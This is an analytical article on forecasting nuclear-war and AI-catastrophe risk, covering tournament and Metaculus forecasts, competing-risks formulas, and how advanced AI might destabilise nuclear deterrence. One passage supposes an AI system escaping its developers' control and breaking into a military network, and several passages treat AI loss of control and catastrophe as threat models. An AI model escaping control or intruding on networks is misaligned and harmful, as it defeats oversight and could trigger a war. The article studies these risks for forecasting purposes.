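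Part of this spread may come from how people handle small probabilities. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed to a companion survey in which the public's extinction estimates were six orders of magnitude lower when respondents had to give odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to such questions, though no one seems to have tested this.

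### How the AI forecasts have fared

The forecasters stopped updating their predictions on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the predictions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

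The evidence that the AI experts' 12% is more accurate than the superforecasters' 2.13% is weak. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. Participants who did well on these questions were as worried about the long run as those who did badly. The experts may also have been an unusual sample. Commenters on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

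The superforecasters' own answers give a better reason to revise their figure. Those who later answered a follow-up survey had given a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070, their median was 1%, so many of them evidently thought it might not arrive by then. If the same ratio held for catastrophe, their 2.13% would become about 9.5%, more than double their figure for nuclear weapons. That is a guess, since nobody asked them about catastrophe under that assumption, but their ranking of the two risks may depend mainly on a view of AI timelines they formed in 2022.

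### The 2024 nuclear survey

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts' median was 5%, with the middle half of their answers between 1% and 18.5%. The superforecasters' median was 1%. The median participant spent nine hours on the project's two questionnaires. Read literally, these forecasts are cumulative incidences, as in the tournament, because the question set no condition about AI.

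These figures look lower than the tournament's because they cover a much shorter period. If the hazard stayed constant, the experts' 5% by 2045 would become about 17% by 2100. The threshold for these figures is also much lower, since the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 80 times as many.

The superforecasters' answers in the two studies are hard to reconcile. Their 2022 figures imply a hazard of about 0.06% a year for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, or roughly 1.3% between the 2024 survey and 2045. The 2024 group gave only 1% for an event that kills 10 million people, which must be at least as likely. The groups had different members, and the news had changed between the surveys, but a difference of a percentage point between two such surveys is too small to need explaining.

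Forecasts are higher for less severe events. In a 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, eleven experts gave a median probability of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. That is equivalent to 0.68% a year, close to the 0.5% a year for any nuclear war in the running example. In 2005, 79 security specialists gave a 20% probability of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that would happen 80% of the time even if the forecast were correct.

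The 2024 survey also collected two kinds of conditional forecasts. In the first questionnaire, the median expert said that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 would multiply the probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. This figure includes whatever the invasion would reveal about the state of the world. In the second questionnaire, which was about policies, participants had to count only what a policy would cause. For example, a treaty between Russia and the United States might reduce the number of weapons, and it might also be a sign that relations had already improved, but participants had to count only the treaty's own effects. Estimating what a policy would achieve requires this second kind of forecast.

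### When the question asks for a share

Metaculus publishes a running aggregate of its users' predictions. In October 2018 a user called Tamay started the Ragnarök series. The headline question, Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), concerns a fall during any five-year period. In companion questions, users assume that such a catastrophe occurs and predict whether a particular cause will be responsible. A forecast of 30% for nuclear war therefore means a 30% chance that nuclear war is responsible if a catastrophe occurs, and the overall chance of a nuclear catastrophe may be much lower.

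Nuclear war's share of the total risk of catastrophe can fall while nuclear danger stays the same. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 6% from nuclear war, 6% from AI and 8% from everything else, and ignore overlaps. The total is 20%, so the nuclear share is 30%. If forecasters then raise the AI estimate to 16% and change nothing else, the total becomes 30% and the nuclear share drops to 20%. A reader who saw only the share might conclude that nuclear war had become less likely. Multiplying the share by the total gives the probability of nuclear catastrophe, which is 6% in both cases.

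In late 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* was 30%. In the *Ragnarök Question Series*, the aggregate share was 30% for nuclear war and 35% for AI, according to Tamay's question on AI. Multiplying each share by the 30% median gives a 9% chance of nuclear catastrophe and a 10.5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. These figures are rough because a different crowd answered each question. Using means instead of medians would raise the AI figure to 14.5%.

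In 2025 the nuclear share on Metaculus was down to 22%, but the headline probability had risen to 35%, so the implied chance of nuclear catastrophe fell only from 9% to 7.7%. The drop in the nuclear share looks more like a correction of shares that added up to too much than a result of growing fear of AI, because by June 2026 AI's share had fallen as well, to 25%. At one point the shares for seven causes added up to 132%, with nuclear war at 30% and AI at 34%. Some excess is legitimate, because two catastrophes could happen before 2100 or one could have two causes. But if users had scaled the shares down to total 100%, nuclear war would have come out at 23% and AI at 26%, very close to the later figures.

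The choice of aggregate matters even more. *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the creator of the series, used predictions that Metaculus weights by each user's track record. In September 2023 these gave 2.86% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 6.16% for AI catastrophe, well below what the unweighted medians implied a year later. Scoring also creates an odd incentive. A commenter on one Metaculus question half-jokingly recommended always predicting that humanity will survive, since nobody will be around to lose points if it does not.

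### Ord's table

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. For the hundred years from 2020, he put the chance of one at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 10 from "unaligned artificial intelligence" and 1 in 6 from all causes together. His estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, while the tournament experts' estimate of catastrophe from AI is only one and a half times their estimate for nuclear war. Much of the gap comes from how Ord defines catastrophe. A nuclear war could kill a billion people and still leave survivors able to rebuild, and he would not count it.

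Ord's event is closer to AI catastrophe as defined here, because it includes a permanent loss of control. It is less clear what he counted as "unaligned". MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists several possibilities, including AI systems that obey a malicious owner and systems that make nuclear deterrence less stable as a side effect. A nuclear war caused by that side effect could belong in either row of the table.

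Humanity's potential can be destroyed only once, so if each row in Ord's table were a cumulative incidence, the rows would add up to his total of 1 in 6, or 16.7%. They add up to about 19%. If they are instead independent net probabilities, they combine to 17.8%, which is closer. Ord may therefore have judged each risk more or less on its own, but he gave round numbers and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, so we can't tell from the sums.

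Agreement between Ord and later forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. The tournament's nuclear question came with a list of earlier forecasts, with Ord's 1 in 1,000 at the top.

### From cumulative incidence to net probability

Suppose that a published pair of figures really are cumulative incidences and a reader wants the net probability of nuclear catastrophe. A simple conversion assumes that there are only two causes, that they are independent, that both hazards are constant, and that each figure covers only the futures in which that event comes first. Let F₁ be the nuclear figure and F₂ the AI figure. The chance that neither event happens is 1 − F₁ − F₂, so the total cumulative hazard is −ln(1 − F₁ − F₂), where ln is the natural logarithm. With constant hazards, the nuclear part of this is F₁ / (F₁ + F₂). The net probability is therefore

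P₁ = 1 − (1 − F₁ − F₂)^(F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)).

In the running example, F₁ is 17.6% and F₂ is 35.2%, and the formula gives the correct net probability, 22.1%. For the tournament experts, with nuclear at 8% and AI at 12%, the net probability of nuclear war is 1 − 0.8^0.4, or about 8.5%. In the next table, the nuclear figure stays at 8% and the AI figure varies.

| AI catastrophe | Net probability of nuclear catastrophe |
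|---|---|
| 2% | 8.1% |
| 12% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 9.6% |
| 60% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 17.5% |

When both figures are small, the correction to add to the nuclear figure is roughly that figure multiplied by half the AI figure. If the hazards are constant, the AI catastrophe comes first in about half of the cases where both would otherwise have happened, and prevents the nuclear one. With a nuclear figure of 8% and an AI figure of 12%, this approximation adds 0.48 percentage points, close to the exact correction of 0.54. If the AI figure is 60% instead, it adds 2.4 points, but the exact correction is 4.5.

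It hardly matters for the tournament's medians whether forecasters meant a cumulative incidence or a net probability, because the difference is half a percentage point, much smaller than the experts' disagreements. But for someone who puts AI catastrophe at 60%, confusing the two changes the nuclear figure by half.

With AI at 60%, the simplifications also start to matter. A nuclear catastrophe does not usually prevent a later AI catastrophe, so a published AI figure may include some AI catastrophes that follow a nuclear one. If it does, and the nuclear catastrophe leaves the AI hazard unchanged, the net probability of nuclear catastrophe is 12.1% instead of 12.5%. Timing makes a bigger difference. If all the AI risk came in the first few years, a nuclear catastrophe could happen in only 40% of futures, and its net probability would be 8/40, or 20%. If all the AI risk came in the last few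 years, the net probability would stay close to 8%. With AI at 12%, the same two extremes give 9.1% and 8%.

The formula also treats every AI catastrophe as ruling out nuclear war. In 2025, Metaculus users gave only a 22% chance that an AI catastrophe meeting the 10% threshold would kill 95% of humanity or more. Less deadly catastrophes might leave states with working arsenals. If only extinction caused by AI rules out nuclear war, and its chance is the tournament experts' 3%, the net nuclear figure is 8.1% instead of 8.5%.

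### Checks before using a forecast

The dates are the first thing to check in a forecast. A nuclear forecast can be converted from one time horizon to another by assuming a constant yearly hazard, as with the 5% by 2045 above. This works badly for AI, whose risk may be concentrated in a few years, and it doesn't work at all for a forecast without an end date. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes a 50% estimate from Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, for "an undefined time period", so that estimate can't be used in any of the formulas.

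Differences in severity are easier to miss, because forecasts use the same word for very different events. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes an expert study in which a "catastrophic outcome" could be more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of such an outcome from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The tournament's AI experts gave 0.35% by 2030, which doesn't contradict the first figure because it is for an event that kills more than 800 million people.

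Some published forecasts are conditional. The 21.5% is conditional on companies staying on their current course, the Ragnarök shares on a catastrophe happening, and the superforecasters' 1% for extinction on artificial general intelligence arriving by 2070. None of these can be compared with an unconditional figure until it is multiplied by the probability of its condition. Even then, the result leaves out futures in which the condition fails, some of which may also contain a catastrophe.

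A final check is to compare the total with its parts. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. In September 2023 the creator of the Ragnarök series listed catastrophe probabilities for seven causes that add up to 12.7%, but the accompanying text put the total at about 17%, assuming independence. The correct total under that assumption is about 12%, and the 17% may have been left over from an earlier version of the table. The 2026 study has a less obvious problem. Its experts gave at least 10% to each of 18 AI risks over five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome by 2030 would be 85% or more. Anyone who finds that too high has to assume that many of the 18 would happen together, or lower some of the individual figures.

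## Estimating nuclear risk before, during and after the arrival of advanced AI

Advanced AI may arrive before 2100 and change how states arm themselves and what they fear from one another, so a forecast of nuclear war by 2100 is unlikely to be able to use a single yearly risk throughout. The forecast covers the years before advanced AI, a transition in which military technology may change faster than governments can respond, and a long period afterwards that could be much safer or much more dangerous than today.

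### The wait for advanced AI

Let T be the number of years until advanced AI would arrive if no nuclear war got in the way, and let h be the yearly hazard of nuclear war until then. If the date were known, the chance of reaching it without a war would be exp(−hT). Since nobody knows the date, a forecaster has to average that chance over the possible dates:

P(war before arrival) = 1 − E[exp(−hT)].

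The E stands for "expected value", an average that weights each date by its probability. A nuclear war might delay AI, but that makes no difference here, because the war would already have come first.

With the running example's illustrative hazard of 0.5% a year, and counting from the end of 2026, the formula gives these results:

| Arrival of advanced AI | Wait | Chance of nuclear war first |
|---|---|---|
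| End of 2028 | 2 years | 1.0% |
| End of 2050 | 24 years | 11.3% |
| Not by 2100 | 74 years, when the count stops | 30.9% |

A forecaster who thinks 2028 and 2050 equally likely should average the two probabilities, which gives 6.2%. Putting the average date, the end of 2039, into the formula gives 6.3%. Using the average date always overestimates the probability, because each extra year of waiting adds less to it than the year before. The error is trivial here, but with a hazard of 2% a year and an even split between a 2-year wait and no AI by 2100, the correct figure is 40.6% and the average date gives 53.2%.

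If AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, the chance that war comes first is the war hazard divided by the sum of the two hazards. With a war hazard of 0.5% a year and an arrival hazard of 5%, that is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or 9.1%. The running example used the same rule to divide the total between nuclear war and AI catastrophe. Arrival behaves like a competing event, even if it does no harm, because it ends the period in which war could come first.

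### Forecasts of the arrival date

The two-year wait is close to the current view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even the member who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest gave only even odds of one before 2029. The group changed its forecast mainly because METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

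The 24-year wait comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

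The two groups were forecasting different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company without the public knowing, but the institute's AGI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the institute's panel must also agree that it exists. These differences explain only part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and that milestone is, if anything, more demanding than the institute's AGI. Timing may also have contributed to the gap, because the panel answered in April and May, six months before METR's estimate.

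Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also shifted back and forth. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, only one of the forecasters it tracks moved their date closer during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. This is a good reason to use a range of dates instead of the one currently in favour.

We can build such a spread from the institute's answers if we treat the medians as one person's beliefs. The answers give a 20% chance of no AGI by 2100, and the other 80% divides into four equal parts at 2039, 2050 and 2065. Placing each part at the middle of its period gives a 16.4% chance of nuclear war before AGI or 2100, whichever comes first. Using the median date of 2050 alone gives only 11.3%, because it leaves out the chance of a much longer wait.

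The date in the formula is when AI starts to change the nuclear hazard, and neither milestone matches it exactly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a country with a large AI lead might be able to disarm a nuclear rival by the mid-2030s, once it had built the satellites and interceptors. Fear of that outcome could raise the hazard years earlier.

### Do short timelines make nuclear war unimportant?

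Someone who expects advanced AI in 2028 might decide to ignore nuclear war because of the 1.0% in the table. The arithmetic is right, and it is a sound reason not to estimate this century's nuclear risk by multiplying today's yearly hazard by 74.

This conclusion depends heavily on how confident the forecaster is that advanced AI will arrive soon. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that it arrives at the end of 2028 and a 20% chance that it does not arrive by 2100. The probability of nuclear war during the wait is then 7.0% instead of about 1%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the scenario with no arrival by 2100. The probability stays near 1% only if the forecaster is almost certain that the wait will be short.

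More importantly, the 1.0% excludes any nuclear war that starts after advanced AI arrives. It equals the total nuclear risk only if that risk ends as soon as AI arrives, and there are reasons to expect the risk to rise at first.

### War during rapid AI progress

Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that the risk of war will rise during a "takeoff", in which AI automates scientific and technological research. The argument starts from a puzzle set out by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things of value, so there should always be some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational states still fight mainly because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain, or because each has private information about its strength and reasons to misrepresent it.

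An AI takeoff could make it harder for states to trust each other's promises and to judge each other's strength. States keep many of their promises because a rival could later punish a breach. If one state is about to gain an unbeatable lead, nobody will be able to punish it, so its rival has little reason to believe a promise not to exploit that lead. The rival may then prefer to fight while it still can. Faster research also creates more military secrets. A state with a hidden advantage can't prove it without giving its rival a chance to respond, so both sides may enter a crisis expecting to win.

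Cotton-Barratt uses the term "fundamental instability" for a situation in which no peaceful arrangement suits everyone. The other danger is a "failure to navigate", in which such an arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it. They might misunderstand the technology, hold out for what they wrongly think is a fair share, or refuse to give up any sovereignty. A leader who expects AI to make popular support unnecessary might also choose a war that benefits nobody else.

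The case against expecting a preventive war is fairly strong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

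In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers what would happen if the United States were on course to build superintelligence alone. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect this to leave it almost powerless, and a 60% chance that China would then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. The attacks might begin with hacking and sabotage, and at the extreme could include nuclear detonations high above the United States to destroy its electronics. Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States would then back down.

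These figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That outcome might not lead to war, since American companies might simply carry on in better-protected data centres. If one in five of these confrontations became nuclear, a hypothetical share, they would add 3.4 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. The ordinary hazard in the running example adds only 1.5 percentage points over three years.

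Automation could also cause a war that nobody planned. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. Brundage also fears that competition will lead companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. A faster race could therefore be safer if rivals can observe one another's progress.

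The total added danger depends on the extra hazard multiplied by the time it lasts, so halving the length of the transition reduces the danger only if the extra hazard less than doubles. Kreps has a good argument that a shorter transition leaves less time for mistakes, but mistakes also become more likely if leaders have only weeks to understand a new weapon. Kreps also assumes a moderate level of transparency, which governments may not be willing to provide during a race.

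Nobody knows how large the increase would be. Cotton-Barratt suggests that, before looking at the details, one might think a tenfold fall in the risk of war is as likely as a tenfold rise. In the running example, where the hazard starts at 0.5% a year, a tenfold fall would take it to 0.05% and a tenfold rise to 5%. The two don't cancel out, because their average is about 2.5%, roughly five times the starting hazard.

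Suppose that advanced AI arrives after two years and raises the nuclear hazard from 0.5% to 2.5% a year for the next three. The cumulative hazard over the five years is 2 × 0.5% + 3 × 2.5%, or 8.5%, so the probability of nuclear war is 1 − exp(−0.085), or 8.1%. This is the same as the probability over 17 years at the ordinary rate. If AI tools for inspecting weapons or negotiating treaties cut the dangerous period from three years to one, the five-year probability would be 4.4%. Cotton-Barratt thinks such tools could help but expects the danger to rise before they are good enough for governments to trust, unless someone speeds up their development.

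The 8.1% estimate for nuclear war doesn't account for AI catastrophe, which is also most likely around this time. If advanced AI had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it arrived, the chance of nuclear war within the five years would fall to 6.7%. If the same 20% risk came at the end of the five years, the chance of nuclear war would still be 8.1%.

Public forecasts also suggest a dangerous few years. In late 2024, the median answer from 36 forecasters to Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* was 10%, and about a year later it was 8%. If all of that probability fell in the five years after AGI, the risk would be about 2% a year. But a world war could stay non-nuclear, and the question's title would also cover a war that began before AGI.

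### AI disasters that leave states standing

A weaker AI disaster that leaves governments and their arsenals in place could easily raise the nuclear hazard. If an AI-designed disease killed millions of people and no one could prove who released it, nuclear states might blame one another. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might break into a military network, and the victims could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. Fearon, who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, expects AGI's worst effects on security to come from putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, more than from wars between great powers. An attack by such a group could still start a crisis between great powers. At a hazard of 2% a year, the chance of nuclear war in the decade after a disaster would be 18.1%, compared with 4.9% at the ordinary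 rate.

A disaster could also frighten governments into cooperating. Brundage points out that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. A disaster's effect on the hazard probably depends on whether governments see it as an accident that threatens them all or as an attack.

### Would safe AI end the nuclear risk?

If AI arrives safely, it might help to end the danger of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help states verify treaties, reduce misunderstandings, and allow governments to make binding promises. It could also end the danger much less peacefully, by allowing one country to disarm all the others. That country would have to defeat its rivals' "second strike", their ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on this ability, because it makes a nuclear attack on a major power close to suicidal.

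In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026), two specialists from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, say they expect countries to remain able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. To prevent retaliation, an attacker could try to destroy the rival's whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles sent in reply. Each is very hard to do with near certainty. Submarines are hard to find because they are quiet, seawater blocks radar, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Missing even one submarine could be ruinous, since it can carry up to 200 warheads. The attacker would also have to find every mobile missile launcher at once, and could never rehearse the attack on the real target.

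Defenders have cheap ways to make their nuclear forces harder to find. In the full conversation, published by 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, dummy launchers and underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the researcher Edward Geist's similar argument that AI may help states deceive as much as it helps them detect. Fearon adds that perfect missile defence would not be enough to protect a state, because a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities.

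Pimpale makes the opposing case on the basis of cost. Today, a missile might cost $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it $10 million, so a rival can add missiles for far less than it costs to defend against them. If AI did most of the design and engineering, a leading country might build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space, radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, and underwater drones to follow the submarines.

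The figures are illustrative, and aerospace companies also have to pay for materials, testing and physical labour. Still, the argument doesn't rely on implausible inventions, and Pimpale notes that the United States already has early versions of some of these projects. The argument's weakest point is probably that rivals would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and have time to act.

Much therefore depends on whether AI advances faster than states can adapt. Winter-Levy warns that if it does, "windows of vulnerability" could open, especially if the advantage comes from software that rivals can't see, such as better analysis of intelligence a country already collects. Adapting can take a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines, whose construction formally began in 2020 and which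 should be ready in 2031. Decoys and netting take far less time, so the threat to mobile launchers may be easier to counter than a sudden weakness in the submarine fleet.

If deterrence survives, it would prevent one country from dominating the rest, but the weapons would remain, along with some chance of nuclear war every year. That chance could be higher than it is today. Winter-Levy expects worried states to build more warheads, drive their launchers faster or let junior commanders order a launch, all of which make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add the possibility of "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. They also expect more proxy wars, because a country with AGI could win conventional conflicts that its rivals wouldn't fight a nuclear war over.

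The collapse of deterrence could raise or lower the hazard. If two states could each destroy the other's weapons by striking first, both would have a reason to strike before the other did, and the hazard would be very high. If only one state could do so, and it disarmed the others without a fight, the risk of nuclear war between states would end. That state might also hold back, as the United States did when it alone had nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

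Metaculus forecasters think nuclear deterrence will probably still hold five years after AGI. In October 2025, the 34 users who had answered will_aldred's (2024) question, *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?*, gave a 30% chance that it would no longer hold. Deterrence might fail through a nuclear war, so this is not the chance that nuclear risk ends.

### Adding up the three periods

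The next table continues the example of a two-year wait and a three-year transition, and covers the years to the end of 2076, the horizon of the running example. All the hazards are hypothetical, and any AI catastrophe is assumed to happen at the end of 2031.

| Outcome of the transition | Nuclear hazard after 2031 | Nuclear war by 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Zero | 8.1% |
| Safe AI that ends the nuclear risk | Zero | 8.1% |
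| Safe AI that leaves deterrence in place | 0.5% a year | 26.7% |
| Weaker AI disaster that makes states more hostile | 2% a year for ten years, then 0.5% | 36.9% |

If a forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, in the order of the table, the overall chance of nuclear war by 2076 is 19.4%. About 1 percentage point of that comes from the years before advanced AI arrives, 7 from the transition and 11 from the years after it.

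The total of 19.4% would fall to 13.9% if the forecaster became sure that safe AI would end the nuclear risk, and rise to 25.0% if they became sure it would leave deterrence in place. Moving the arrival of AI from 2028 to 2030 would change the total by less than half a percentage point.

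## Estimating how a nuclear war would change the risk from AI

The competing-risks formulas stop at the first catastrophe in each possible future. This is enough for estimating the chance of nuclear war but not of AI catastrophe, because civilisation would probably survive a nuclear war and the survivors might later build advanced AI. The estimate for AI catastrophe therefore has to include the years after a war, when the AI hazard could be lower than before, higher, or zero for a while.

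Medical researchers meet the same problem when patients fall ill and die later. Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno (2023), in *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, followed 34,491 people in the Valencia region of Spain who had left hospital after breaking a hip. Some broke a hip again, and some died, with or without a second fracture. A competing-risks model stops following patients at the second fracture, although their excess risk of death is even higher after it. The researchers fitted such a model and another that kept following patients after the second fracture. The models' estimates for first events agreed, but only the model with the longer follow-up could estimate the chance of dying after another fracture.

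### Three transitions instead of two

Their second model was an illness-death model, which has a starting state, a survivable event and a terminal event. It goes back to the statisticians Fix and Neyman, according to *Marginal Structural Illness-Death Models for Semi-Competing Risks Data* (2022). For the two risks here, the starting state is a world that has had neither catastrophe, nuclear war is the survivable event, and AI catastrophe is the terminal one. Three hazards connect them:

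- h₁(t) is the hazard of nuclear war before either event has happened.
- h₂(t) is the hazard of AI catastrophe before either event has happened.
- h₃(t, u) is the hazard of AI catastrophe at time t in a world where a nuclear war began at time u.

The hazards h₁ and h₂ are the cause-specific hazards used so far. The new hazard, h₃, depends on two times because the AI industry would be in a very different condition one year after a war than forty years after it. Llopis-Cardona and colleagues similarly let the hazard of death after a second fracture depend on how long ago that fracture had happened.

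Let S(u) again be the probability that neither event has happened by time u, and let H₃(u, t) be the post-war AI hazard added up from the start of the war until t. Then

P(AI catastrophe by t) = ∫ h₂(u) S(u) du + ∫ h₁(u) S(u) [1 − exp(−H₃(u, t))] du,

with both integrals taken from u = 0 to u = t. The first integral is F₂, the probability that an AI catastrophe comes first. The second covers the route by way of war. For each moment u, it multiplies the probability that a nuclear war begins then by the probability that an AI catastrophe follows before t. A war that kills everyone fits into the formula as one after which h₃ is zero for good.

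In medicine, the survivable event usually makes the terminal one more likely. For example, *High-Dimensional Survival Analysis* (2022) notes that cancer progression is often a strong precursor of death. With nuclear war and AI, people disagree even about whether the first would raise or lower the risk from the second. Doctors also have records of what happens to patients after the survivable event, and *SemiCompRisks* (2018) points out that such data can show how the two events depend on each other. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so we have to estimate h₃ by argument.

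### The running example after a war

The next table uses the running example's illustrative hazards, 0.5% a year for nuclear war and 1% a year for AI catastrophe before any war. Only h₃ changes from row to row. Because of rounding, the entries in some rows add up to 0.1 more or less than the total.

| AI hazard after a nuclear war | AI catastrophe comes first | AI catastrophe follows a war | AI catastrophe by 2076 |
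|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 2% a year | 35.2% | 7.1% | 42.3% |
| Stays at 1% a year | 35.2% | 4.2% | 39.3% |
| Halves to 0.5% a year | 35.2% | 2.3% | 37.4% |
| Zero for 20 years, then 1% a year | 35.2% | 1.8% | 36.9% |
| Zero for good | 35.2% | 0% | 35.2% |

The totals differ by only seven percentage points because nuclear war comes first in 17.6% of futures, and often so late that little of the 50 years remains. Whatever the post-war world is like, the total must lie between 35.2%, if no nuclear war is followed by an AI catastrophe, and 52.8%, if every one is.

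The assumption would matter much more to someone living after a nuclear war. If the war began at the end of 2036, the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 40 years would be 33.0% with an unchanged hazard, 18.1% with a halved one and 55.1% with a doubled one.

A lower figure for AI catastrophe does not make nuclear war beneficial, because that figure excludes the deaths and damage from the war itself. The case most favourable to war in the table assumes that a war would end AI development for good. Even then, the chance of AI catastrophe is only 4.2 percentage points lower than in a world where nuclear war is impossible, while the chance of nuclear war is 17.6 points higher, or roughly four nuclear wars for each AI catastrophe avoided. The chance of at least one of the two catastrophes is 52.8% in every row, compared with 39.3% in the world without nuclear war.

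### How a war could delay AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a forecasting contest, gives the fullest list of ways that war could delay AI. Most of them involve computer chips. A war could destroy the factories that make advanced chips, or the plants that supply those factories. Some suppliers make a critical component at a single site, so one bomb could halt chip production in several countries. Even an undamaged factory would stop if ships no longer brought it chemicals and spare parts.

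Data centres need electricity as well as chips, and a war could cut it off by destroying power stations, transmission lines or fuel supplies. Much of the world's AI expertise is in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that losing thousands of specialists there to death, conscription or evacuation could set progress back by years. The threat of war might scare off investors even before the fighting started, and afterwards there might be few customers left to pay for new chip factories.

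How much these losses would matter depends on how close AI developers already were. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect an invasion of Taiwan to cause years of delay only if it comes before the world has built enough computing hardware for the AI in question. Chips already running in data centres don't need a working fab, so a war in 2028 might slow AI less than one in 2023 would have, if the data centres and their power supplies survived.

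### A regional war, Taiwan and a full exchange

The war that began between the United States, Israel and Iran in February 2026 is a recent example of a distant regional conflict. It was not nuclear, but it stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined the effects of the strait staying closed for many more months. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, so power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its fabs. The Gulf also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use for cooling, but chipmakers can outbid most other buyers.

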